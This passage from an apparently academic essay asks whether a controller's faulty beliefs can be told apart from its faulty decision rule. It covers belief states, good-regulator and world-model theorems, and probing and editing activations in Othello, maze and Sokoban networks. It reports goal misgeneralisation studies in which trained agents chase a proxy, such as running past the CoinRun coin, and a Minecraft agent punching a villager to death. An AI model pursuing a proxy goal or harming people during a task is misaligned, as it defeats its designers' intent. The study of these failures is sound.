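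For a POMDP whose model is known, some optimal policy depends on the history only through the belief $\beta$. Two histories that lead to the same belief give the same probabilities for the outcomes of any later actions, so the same actions are best after both. In the LQG problem, the belief is a bell curve whose width the designers can compute in advance, so the estimate $\hat{x}$ is enough. In a POMDP too, designers need the dynamics $P$ both to update the belief and to work out the best action for each belief.

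In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) explains that the classical results show that belief states can implement optimal control, but don't show that it requires them. The theorem therefore doesn't support the stronger claim in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) that competent behaviour under partial observation "requires an internal belief".

A table that listed the best action for every possible history would be optimal without computing any probabilities. A smaller controller might track less than the full belief. If a lander should stop its engines once the probability of touchdown exceeds 95 per cent, its controller only has to determine whether the probability is above that threshold, and a count of recent positive readings might be enough. An engineer who knows $P$ and $O$ can compute $\beta$ from a trained network's inputs, which shows that the network could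 have inferred $\beta$ but doesn't establish that it did. The network may also be far from optimal, in which case little can be concluded about it from a theorem about optimal policies.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves theorems about what a controller has to remember when it may be in either of two environments and isn't told which. If both environments lead it to the same visible state but need different actions there, a controller that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memory contents in each. For the tank, the two environments could be a new pump and a worn one. At 10 centimetres above target, the new pump needs a setting of −10 and the worn one needs −20.

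They also give a lower bound on the difference. Let $\varepsilon$ be how far the controller falls short of the optimal value, $g$ the loss from choosing the wrong action, $\rho$ the minimum probability of reaching the shared state, and $\gamma^t$ the discount on rewards at that time. If the state comes at the same time in both environments, then

$$\text{difference between the memory distributions} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^{t} g}$$

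With $\varepsilon = 0.9$, $g = 10$, $\rho = 1$ and $\gamma^t = 0.9$, the difference is at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. An observer who saw only the memory could then tell two equally likely environments apart at least 90 per cent of the time.

The theorem doesn't assume Bayesian updating, so it can apply to networks. But it doesn't specify what the memory represents. A controller could satisfy the theorem by storing the fact that the pump is weak, or by storing only a larger gain, as the direct adaptive scheme does. Yamin and colleagues need further assumptions to show that the dynamics can be decoded from the memory. The memory has to contain enough information to predict how well each action would serve a range of extra goals, chosen to test what happens one step ahead.

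Nayebi reaches a related result for controllers that do well on average across a set of prediction tasks. Their memory must separate histories that lead to clearly different predictions on those tasks. He adds that no such theorem can show that a controller must make a distinction its goals never test.

### Being a model and having one

In STAMP, Leveson gives four conditions for controlling a process: a goal, the ability to affect the process, the ability to observe its state, and a model. The controller "must be (or contain) a model of the system", so a controller without a separate model can still qualify. But Leveson later writes that an effective controller must know the current state and be able to estimate how various actions would change it. A proportional controller with a gain of 2 cannot meet this much more demanding requirement, because it cannot estimate the effect of any pump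 setting.

The weaker wording resembles the title of a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In their set-up, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and response together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcomes as predictable as possible by minimising their entropy. Suppose a regulator sometimes gives different responses to the same state. If those responses lead to different outcomes, the regulator can lower the entropy by favouring one of them. Otherwise, the variation is unnecessary. So the simplest of the best regulators always give the same response to the same state.

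Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to responses a model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that, even by this definition, the proof covers only good regulators without unnecessary complexity. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) objects that the mapping could assign the same action to every state, in which case it would hardly count as a model. Entropy is also an odd measure of good control, since a tank whose level is always 30 centimetres too high has perfectly predictable outcomes.

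In 1976, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the internal model principle for linear controllers. If a controller must remove the error completely despite a lasting disturbance, and keep doing so when the process changes slightly, it must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance. For a constant leak, the copy is the integral term of a PID controller, which can hold a constant value. For a leak that rises and falls once an hour, the controller needs a component that can oscillate once an hour.

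The principle depends on the requirement to cope with changes. If the tank loses 3 centimetres a minute and $b = 1$, the rule $u = 3 - 2x$ keeps the level on target without an integral term. When wear reduces $b$ to 0.5, the same rule leaves the level permanently 1.5 centimetres too low, whereas an integral term would bring it back to the target. The integral term models the disturbance, not the pump, and it works without the right value of $b$ anywhere in the controller. The principle therefore doesn't show that a good controller contains the dynamics model that STAMP's process model includes.

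Virgo and colleagues prove a more general theorem by changing what it means to have a model. Their controller has an internal state, a function that updates this state after each sensor reading, and a function that determines the action from it. They call the controller a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of combined controller and process states that all satisfy the goal, and that the system never leaves once inside. For each controller state, an observer can then find the process states paired with it in this set and treat them as the ones the controller believes possible.

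Suppose a float switch has to keep a tank between levels 1 and 4. While the switch is on, the water rises one level a minute. At level 4 the switch turns off and the water falls one level a minute, until the switch turns on again at level 1. The switch is on only at levels 1, 2 and 3, so "on" can be interpreted as the belief that the water is at one of these levels. A minute later, the water must be at 2, 3 or 4. If it hasn't reached 4, it is at 2 or 3, but the switch is still on, so the attributed belief is still "1, 2 or 3". That belief is true but vaguer than it could be. Virgo and colleagues allow beliefs to lose information in this way, and show that every good regulator has an interpretation of this kind.

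They emphasise that the beliefs belong partly to the observer, who chooses the goal and the set of states. They also accept that some of the models are trivial, such as that of a doorstop, which has a single belief that never changes. This fits STPA's use of beliefs to describe a controller's role, but such a description isn't evidence that a network has a component that could be repaired.

The theorem is also about controllers that succeed, and the beliefs it attributes to them are true of the process they regulate. For a controller that has failed, an analyst can only look for another process it would have regulated well. The Mars Polar Lander's shutdown logic would have worked on a lander whose legs sent no false signals. An analyst can therefore interpret the software as having a model of that lander, which is close to Thomas's diagnosis of a flawed process model.

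### What success at many goals reveals

Richens and colleagues ask what must be true of an agent that can pursue many different goals. They assume an environment with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, where the agent can observe every state and reach any state from any other. The agent receives a goal and always chooses the same action in the same situation. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For each goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible probability.

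Under these assumptions, anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can work out the transition probabilities. Suppose a valve opens on 70 per cent of attempts. The investigator gives the agent an either-or goal over 100 attempts: it can aim for at most $r$ openings or for more than $r$, and its first action shows which it has chosen. If $r$ is 50, a competent agent will aim for more than 50. If $r$ is 90, it will aim for at most 90. Its choice switches when $r$ is near 70, which reveals the probability. In general, the error in the estimate $\hat{P}$ of a transition probability $P$ satisfies

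$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.22 when $n = 11$ and 0.07 when $n = 101$. Agents that can handle longer sequences therefore yield more accurate estimates of the dynamics.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle longer goals. But they prove that nothing can be learned about the transition probabilities from an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes, even if it behaves optimally.

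In this theorem, an agent "contains" a world model only in the sense that its policy determines the dynamics, so the information must be somewhere in the agent. The proof doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan, or that its weights have a separate place for it. It also doesn't cover hidden states. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the state, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. The extension works even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the hidden states. After its first choice, the agent can move at random and may reach a goal without knowing it. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying dynamics. This fits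 Nayebi's warning that different hidden dynamics can produce the same observable behaviour.

Many learned controllers fall outside these theorems simply because training gave them only one goal. The landing network in the first section, for example, can't be told to aim for a different outcome, so nobody can observe how its choice would change. Investigators could try the method on a network that accepts instructions, but the method recovers the true dynamics from an agent that does well, and after an accident they want to know what a failed agent got wrong about those dynamics.

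Richens and colleagues offer a variant that recovers the agent's own model of the environment, including its errors. The procedure is the same, but they assume that the agent would do well if its model were true, instead of assuming that it does well in the real environment. The new assumption still requires the agent to choose nearly the best actions given its beliefs, however, so it rules out a seriously flawed control algorithm.

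## Why behaviour alone does not show which component is at fault

After an accident, investigators can't assume that a controller's beliefs were true, or that it decided well given those beliefs. They may have a record of the readings it received and the commands it gave. But even a perfect record, covering every reading the controller could receive, can fit either a flawed process model or a flawed control algorithm equally well.

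### Two braking controllers

Suppose a controller in a car decides whether to brake for a possible obstacle. Each sensor reading has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that reading with an obstacle ahead divided by its probability on a clear road. The controller also has prior odds, which express how common obstacles are, and a cost ratio, which is the cost of hitting an obstacle divided by the cost of braking for nothing. By Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio times the prior odds gives the odds of an obstacle after the reading. Braking has the lower expected cost if

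$$\text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{prior odds} \times \text{cost ratio} > 1$$

If the correct odds are 1:100 and the correct cost ratio is 1,000, their product is 10, and the car should brake for any reading with a likelihood ratio above 0.1. Controller A uses the correct cost ratio but odds of 1:1,000, while Controller B uses the correct odds but a cost ratio of 100. The product is 1 in each case, so both controllers brake only when the likelihood ratio is above 1.

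Now the camera picks up a blurred shape with a likelihood ratio of 0.5. The true odds of an obstacle are 1:200, so driving on has five times the expected cost of braking. Both controllers drive on, A because it puts the odds at 1:2,000 and B because it gives too little weight to a collision. In STAMP's terms, A has a flawed process model and B a flawed control algorithm, at least if B's cost ratio expresses only a priority and not a false belief about how hard the car would hit. The two controllers act the same on every reading, so their behaviour shows only the combined effect of the odds and the cost ratio, as with the gain of the tank controllers.

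Giving both controllers the true odds distinguishes them, because A's threshold drops to 0.1 while B's stays at 1. The table also includes a controller C, whose two errors cancel out.

| Controller | Prior odds | Cost ratio | Brakes above | With its odds set to 1:100 | With its odds multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1:100 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| A | 1:1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
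| B | 1:100 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| C | 1:1,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last column shows that the information has to be absolute. If engineers tell A and B only that obstacles are ten times as common today as usual, both thresholds drop to 0.1 and the engineers still cannot tell which is which. C brakes at the right readings until someone corrects its odds, and then it brakes even for readings that are almost a hundred times as likely on a clear road as on one with an obstacle.

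This test requires the controller to have an input for the base rate, replace its own odds with the new figure, leave its cost ratio unchanged and calculate a new threshold. A controller that stores only the threshold can do none of this, like the program that stored only the tank's gain.

B's result is also ambiguous, because a controller that ignored the new figure would stay at 1 too. Engineers can check for this by entering a false figure. If they enter odds of 1:10, B should move to 0.1 and A to 0.01. However, a trained network usually has no input for a base rate. Engineers could add one and retrain the network, but retraining might remove the flaw they were trying to diagnose.

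### Trading a belief for a cost

The same exchange is possible in any decision that minimises expected loss. For a reading $y$, the best action $a$ is the one with the smallest value of

$$\sum_s \text{prior}(s) \times \text{likelihood}(y \mid s) \times \text{loss}(s, a)$$

If we multiply the prior probability of one state by ten and divide every loss in that state by ten, each term in the expected loss stays the same. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one then changes every action's expected loss by the same factor, so the best action stays the same. *Some comments about James Watson's and Chris Holmes' "Approximate Models and Robust Decisions"* (2016) attributes this point to the statistician Herman Rubin, who made it in 1987, and calls the lack of attention to it regrettable.

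The likelihood is also part of the product. Another controller could have the right odds and the right costs, but treat every reading as ten times weaker evidence of an obstacle than it is. It would behave exactly like A and B. Leveson and Thomas count beliefs about sensors as part of the process model, so this controller and A both have flawed process models, but this controller needs a better interpretation of its sensor, while A needs a better base rate.

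*Revealed Information* (2024) considers an observer who sees a decision-maker's choices but not the information behind them. If the observer may choose both the prior and the utilities (the values of the outcomes), they can trivially explain any choices by making the decision-maker indifferent between all the actions it takes. Once the observer fixes the utilities, the choices identify a set of possible priors. For example, someone who knew that a braking controller's cost ratio was 1,000 could infer odds of 1:1,000 from its threshold. Someone who wrongly assumed that ratio for controller B would infer the same odds, which would be false for B.

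The problem remains when choices are noisy, as real ones are. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) fits a model with separate parameters for beliefs and utilities, and applies the approach to decisions by large language models, the networks behind chatbots. In a standard check, which fits the model to choices simulated from known parameters, the fitting procedure recovered a third parameter precisely but left wide uncertainty about beliefs and utilities, and its errors in the two were correlated. Fixing the zero and the unit of the utility scale did not help, because the data mainly constrained the combination of beliefs and utilities.

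### Any aim fits any policy

These results assume that the controller minimises expected loss, which a trained network may not do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They ask whether an observer can infer people's preferences from their behaviour, given that people often act against their own interests. They divide a policy into a reward function, which scores each action in each state, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's biases and mistakes. They assume the observer already knows the environment and the complete policy, so watching the agent for longer can't help.

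Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof is short, because the planner can ignore the reward and always output the policy. A braking controller's behaviour therefore fits some strange interpretations. The controller may have no aim and follow a fixed table. Its only aim may be to do, at every moment, what it does. Or it may have the opposite aim and always pick the option that serves that aim worst.

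STAMP divides the controller differently from the split into planner and reward, which would put A's false odds in the planner and B's cost ratio in the reward. STAMP's control algorithm includes both the aim and the rule for pursuing it. But the same proof works for STAMP's components, because Leveson and Thomas allow a control algorithm to use earlier inputs and outputs as well as the process model. Whatever beliefs an analyst attributes to a controller, some possible control algorithm ignores them and computes the observed actions directly from the inputs.

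Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out such contrived algorithms. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description. Running a planner on a reward takes little code, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy it produces. Turning the policy into one of the contrived explanations also takes little code, so they are all close to the minimum length. Reversing both the aim and the planner adds little code too, so a controller that tries to avoid collisions is about as simple as one that seeks them and plans as badly as it can.

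This argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which these conversions are short. Otherwise, someone could design a language that gives the sensible explanation the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that the sensible explanation of a human being is much longer than the minimum, because human biases are so irregular. That second argument doesn't apply to the braking controllers, whose sensible explanations consist of two numbers and a multiplication. Simplicity might well rule out a controller that seeks collisions, but it can't distinguish between A and B, because each has one wrong number.

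### Varied situations and knowledge of the training

Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work showing that if an observer can assume a controller acts optimally, they can recover its reward by watching it in a sufficiently varied set of environments. Without that assumption, the ambiguity may persist however many environments the observer sees. For example, if controller A underestimated the odds tenfold on every road and controller B undervalued collisions tenfold on every road, their thresholds would match everywhere.

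Richens and colleagues describe how policy, goal and world model can each be derived from the other two. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning, the usual method of inferring rewards, derives the goal from a policy and a model. Their own procedure derives the model from a policy and a goal. An investigator who has only the policy, however, is missing both the goal and the model. Cifuentes finds that even when the goal is known, the recovered model is less accurate if the agent acts partly at random.

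Knowledge of how a network was trained is more promising, because it provides evidence beyond the network's behaviour. Suppose engineers find that a braking network's training score weighted collisions correctly, but its training data contained only one obstacle for every thousand clear stretches of road. The network's history then resembles A's, and retraining with a better mix of data should lower the threshold. If the data were right but the score gave collisions too little weight, the engineers should correct the score. Either finding can guide a repair, even if it doesn't show that the network stores the odds of an obstacle separately from the weight it gives a collision. Armstrong and Mindermann think people judge one another similarly, using shared assumptions that nobody could learn from observation alone about what others want and how reasonable they are.

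### The agent that ran past the coin

Sometimes engineers know the training in full and still can't choose between the two diagnoses. In CoinRun, a simple video game, a figure starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play it on 100,000 randomly generated levels, for 200 million time steps. The network saw only the current image and had no memory. It received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

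Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. It occurs when an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward from the intended one. If the agent got stuck or died instead, that would be a failure of capability. They write that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding the environment's dynamics, and goals to the reward function. This division has no obvious place for a false belief about where the coin is, which in STAMP would be an error in the state estimate.

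Their formal definition leaves none either. It compares two explanations of a path, one in which an agent pursues some reward and another in which a "device" gives fixed responses to what it observes. To count as goal misgeneralisation, a path must earn low reward and be more probable under the first explanation. The researchers tested this on artificial paths through a grid. The method gave the agent explanation a probability of 0.9999 for paths that led to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for paths that wandered randomly until they met a familiar route. But an agent that was looking for the goal and believed it hadn't moved would take the same paths as one that was aiming for the old location.

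The CoinRun agent can therefore be described in two ways. It may aim for the coin and believe that the coin is at the end of the level, in which case the process model is at fault. That belief would be sensible after 100,000 levels in which it was true, and Langosco and colleagues write that such an agent "might not recognize the coin" elsewhere. Or it may aim for the end of the level, and would do so even if it registered the coin correctly, in which case the control algorithm is at fault.

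An experiment with the end wall does not show whether the agent's control algorithm or its process model is at fault. The researchers made the wall permeable to find out whether the agent aimed for the wall or simply moved right, and it passed through all 114 times it reached the wall. An agent that believed the coin was beside the wall should have stopped, but one that believed the coin was further right would have carried on, and without a memory it could hold that belief indefinitely. For each aim of this kind, an analyst can find a belief that produces the same movements.

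The network had a second output, the critic, which estimated future reward. Training used these estimates to improve the policy, but the agent didn't use them to choose actions. Across 950 images, the estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no significant difference. Langosco and colleagues describe the wall as the critic's proxy for the intended goal. One could as easily call this a false belief, because an estimate of future reward is a prediction, and the critic predicted a reward where there was no longer a coin.

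Changing the training data helped, but this doesn't show which reading is right. Langosco and colleagues found that random coin positions in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of a level could then find coins anywhere. Such levels would correct a false belief, because they contain evidence that the coin's position varies. They would also correct a wrong aim, because an agent that runs to the end and misses the coin gets no reward.

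### What later experiments add

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, measured how much of such an agent's success was accidental. Their agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels, while a program that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50 per cent. They attributed the small difference to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. They then used their company's proprietary method to generate two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for going right. After they retrained the agent on the coin reward, it succeeded in 71.70 per cent of levels. But retraining can change the whole network, so the improvement doesn't show which component was at fault.

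To try to rule out plain incompetence, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) measures how well an agent does on a proxy goal as well as on the true one. A low score on the true goal with a high score on the proxy is good evidence that the agent has kept its skills, but an agent with the right goal and a false belief about where to pursue it could get the same scores.

The term "goal misgeneralisation" can obscure which component is at fault. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) apply it to an agent that plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather wood by punching trees. When a villager in brown clothes stood still under green leaves, the agent punched him to death. By their account, it mistook him for a tree trunk. In STAMP's terms, that is a false belief about the current state, and the agent's goal of collecting wood may have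 been the intended one.

*Understanding RL Vision* (2020) analyses the network of an agent trained on the original CoinRun game, where the coin is also at the end. One pattern in the network's activations detected coins and raised the critic's estimate of success. When the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape next to a wall in the background as a coin, the estimate briefly rose from 95 to 98 per cent. So training with the coin in a fixed position can produce a network that detects coins.

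That pattern may depend on the coin's usual surroundings. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021), a forum post by jbkjr and Langosco, reports that the same tools no longer revealed one clear coin detector when the coin was in random places. Several patterns responded to coins together with other things, such as saws or coloured ground, and the post calls the results somewhat inconclusive. Jacob Hilton, who worked on the 2020 analysis, suggested in a comment that the coin might activate the detector less in its new position, or that later layers might give the detector's signal less weight. He thought it was probably a mixture of both. The first explanation is roughly the process-model diagnosis and the second the control-algorithm diagnosis, although both concern the critic and not the policy that moved the agent. Hilton also noted that the test levels came from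 a slightly different version of the game, so the coin's position wasn't the only change.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) come to a different conclusion in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They let a CoinRun agent hand control to an expert agent whenever it was uncertain. The CoinRun agent rarely asked for help when it met the misplaced coin, and asked most often at the right-hand wall. This could mean that it had expected the coin to be there, which would support the belief reading, but it might also have been uncertain about what to do next after reaching the end of its usual route.

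They then trained two helper programs on the levels with moved coins to decide when the expert should take over. A helper that saw the game image called the expert 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A helper that saw only the activations from the agent's last layer before its output called the expert 6.1 per cent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 per cent without it, and seemed to respond to ledges. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent doesn't represent the coin at all. Their evidence is indirect, and it concerns a late layer, where a network may already have discarded information that its output doesn't need, so an earlier layer could still have registered the coin.

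### Ignoring correct feedback

The CoinRun agent received a correct image that showed the coin. In the Handbook, a controller that receives correct information but "interprets it incorrectly or ignores it" has an inadequate process model. Leveson and Thomas write that a controller may ignore information because it is disabled, switched off or busy with another task, or because it lacks a process model with the conditions it would need to update. If Trinh and colleagues are right, the last reason fits the CoinRun agent well, because the agent has no belief about the coin at all.

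But a controller in the two-step loop can ignore information at either step. It can fail to register the information in its beliefs, which is a failure in *update*, or it can register it and then choose an action without taking it into account, which is a failure in *choose*. The Handbook's heading fits only the failure in *update*. Controllers A and B both drive on after the blurred shape, and an observer might say that both ignored it, but B estimated the odds of an obstacle correctly.

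Leveson and Thomas do attribute the crew's failure to switch off the brake computer to the control algorithm, because they know that a gap in the operating procedures led to it. The procedures are evidence about the crew's decision beyond the action itself. An analyst of a network who knows only that the coin made no difference to the agent's movements has no such evidence, and would be classifying the flaw by the wording of a list.

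The classification would matter if engineers tried a smaller repair than retraining the whole network. They might improve only the layers that detect objects, but this would help only if the later layers already make the agent head for a coin once it is detected. To predict whether the repair would work, engineers need to know whether the coin changes the network's activations and whether those changes affect where the agent goes.

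## Whether a network's current beliefs can be found and changed

A trained network can store only part of its process model in the same weights as its control algorithm, although people often say the two are stored together. A landing network has the same weights just before and just after touchdown, but a belief about whether the lander is on the ground has to change at that moment. If the network has a state estimate, it must be in the activations, which change with every input. The weights contain what stays constant during a descent: how the lander responds to its engines, how to interpret the leg sensors, and when to stop. So the decision rule shares the weights with the dynamics model and the rule for updating beliefs.

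Some knowledge can be in either the weights or the activations. A network with a memory may infer during a run that the pump it controls is worn, and keep that information in its activations. A language model stores the capital of France in its weights, but when someone asks for it, the activations also briefly represent "Paris". Changing an activation affects only the current run, because the next run starts from the same weights.

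### Reading a belief and altering it

A large network computes a great many activations for each input, and none of them has a label. Three tests together would give good grounds for calling a pattern among them the belief that the lander is on the ground:

- Someone who sees only the activations can tell whether the lander is on the ground.
- The pattern follows the evidence. It appears at touchdown, and perhaps also when a false signal imitates a touchdown.
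- Altering the pattern alters the action as the belief would, even though the input stays the same. The engines stop if engineers insert the pattern and keep firing if they remove it.

To read out a belief, researchers usually train a probe, which is a small program separate from the network. They run the network on many inputs for which they know the truth, such as simulated descents, and save the activations $h$ from one layer. They then train the probe to predict the truth from $h$, and test it on descents that it hasn't seen. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

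$$\Pr(\text{on the ground}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + c)}}$$

Training sets the constant $c$ and one number in $w$ for each activation. The network's own weights don't change.

A high score can be misleading, because a powerful probe might itself compute the answer from traces of the network's inputs, which include leg signals and altitude. Researchers therefore keep the probe simple. They also train the same kind of probe on the raw input, or on the activations of an untrained network, and check that it does much worse.

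They can then use $w$ to intervene, because moving the activations along $w$ shifts the probe's answer from no toward yes. They pause the network at that layer, replace $h$ with $h + \alpha w$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change, and let the remaining layers compute the action. Any large disturbance might change the action, so they compare the result with the effect of random changes to $h$ of the same size.

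### The Othello board

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) applied these methods to the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares, and each move must trap at least one opposing disc, which then changes colour. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the list of squares played so far and learned to predict the next one, without being given the rules or shown a board.

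The network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time. When the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so the network can't simply have memorised games.

Linear probes recovered the board poorly, misjudging at least 20 per cent of the squares, compared with about 27 per cent for an untrained network. A probe with one extra layer misjudged only about 1.7 per cent at the network's best layer, compared with about 26 per cent in the untrained network. Probes of moderate size read a square most accurately when its contents had been unchanged for some time, but not for too long. Li and colleagues infer that the network's representation of a square is uncertain for a while before it updates, and later loses some of the information.

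For the intervention, they chose a square and adjusted the network's activations in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed as errors. Over 1,000 positions, the average number of errors was 0.12 with the intervention and 2.68 without it. For another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The network could not have seen those boards in training, so it must have been applying something like the rules to the edited board.

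The researchers had to repeat the change at several layers. In one example, they changed a disc's colour at a single layer, and the next layer changed it back, presumably because the list of moves was still available. Engineers who overwrite a false belief may have the same difficulty if the network still has access to the evidence that produced it.

Later work explained why the linear probes had failed. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the network predicts moves for each side in turn, so "mine" and "yours" are more useful to it than "black" and "white". Linear probes do recover the board when its squares are labelled this way. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes follow-up experiments in which simple vector arithmetic of the kind shown above was enough to edit the network's representation of the board. This largely answers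 the objection in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) that the original probes might have computed the board themselves. It also means that a failed probe is weak evidence, since the network had the information in a simple form and the researchers had chosen the wrong labels.

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) reports similar results for chess, where linear probes recovered the board and interventions could make the network play better or worse. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the earlier Othello findings as a two-step procedure in which the network updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves. These steps closely resemble *update* and *choose*, although the Othello network controls nothing and has no aim beyond predicting a move.

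### A location in a maze

The researchers who trained the CoinRun agent also trained a network to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top-right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the network's activations to find out why.

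The researchers first showed that the network's choice between the cheese and the corner wasn't random. In about 5,000 mazes, three distances between the cheese, the corner and the square where the routes divide predicted the choice correctly 82.4 per cent of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time. Halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16, which roughly correspond to the layout of the maze. In 11 of these grids, the researchers saw high values wherever the cheese was.

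They then replaced these 11 grids with the ones the network had computed for a different maze. The network's preferred move at the dividing square changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The grids therefore mainly carry the cheese's location, but also affect the moves in some other way. Setting just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent to the corresponding place, even when the real cheese was somewhere else. This didn't work everywhere, and was less effective far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese was more effective than any edit, so the network must also register the cheese in ways the researchers didn't find.

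These results help with the question that the CoinRun experiments left open. Trinh and colleagues inferred that the CoinRun agent had no representation of the coin. If so, it failed at *update*. The maze network, however, does register the cheese. In one example, Mini and colleagues inserted the grids from a maze where the cheese was far from the corner, and the agent ignored that location, as it often ignores real cheese in such places. The mistake therefore seems to happen in later layers, after the network has registered the cheese's location, which suggests a flaw in *choose*.

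Mini and colleagues call the 11 grids goal representations, whereas in STAMP's terms the location of the cheese belongs to the state estimate. The experiment can't show which description is better, because the network uses the location only to go there, so "the cheese is here" and "go here" would have the same effect on its moves. To distinguish them, researchers would need a network that also uses the location for something else, such as avoiding the cheese on request.

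A successful edit doesn't show that the original belief was false, either. Controller B from the previous section has correct odds but a flawed control algorithm. If engineers multiplied its odds by ten, it would brake for the right readings, but only because the new, false belief would compensate for the flaw.

### Plans in Sokoban

Activations can also contain decisions that the network hasn't yet carried out. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A box pushed into a corner can't be pulled out, so planning ahead helps. The agent wasn't given a separate model of the game to plan with.

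The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes trained on the raw picture of the board. When the researchers made the agent wait five moves at the start, the probes' predictions improved as it waited, which suggests it was using the time to refine a plan.

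They then built levels with a short and a long route, and added the probes' vectors to the activations to make the agent plan the long one. When they edited the last of the agent's three layers, the agent took the long route in 98.8 per cent of the levels where the edit concerned its own path, and in 80.6 per cent of those where it concerned a box's. Random vectors of similar size produced the long route in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of levels, respectively. At the first layer, edits to a box's route succeeded in only 56.2 per cent of levels, against 31.5 per cent for random vectors.

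Leveson and Thomas include what the process will do next in the process model, so a pattern in the network that represents "this box will move left" could count as a belief. But the box will move left only because the agent is going to push it, so the same pattern is also a decision. Researchers can read it out, and altering it alters the action. Unlike a belief about the present, however, it changes whenever the agent changes its plan, even if the board stays the same.

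The labels used to train a probe help to distinguish a belief from a step in *choose*. Li and colleagues could work out the Othello board from the moves already played, regardless of what the network predicted next. Bush and colleagues could label a square only after watching what the agent did in the rest of the level. A probe trained on labels like these, which come from the controller's own later actions, may have found a step in *choose* instead of a belief.

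In Sokoban, the agent sees the whole board and the rules never change, so a bad plan can't be due to missing feedback. It could still come from wrongly predicting what a push will do or from searching the options poorly, and reading out the finished plan doesn't distinguish between these.

### One belief with many uses

Language models use the same information for many purposes, which makes it easier to tell a belief from an instruction to act. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied several of the Claude models made by the company Anthropic. They didn't train probes on labelled examples. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a small change in the activations $h_\ell$ affects the final layer, now or later in the text, and averaged the result over a thousand text samples:

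$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}$$

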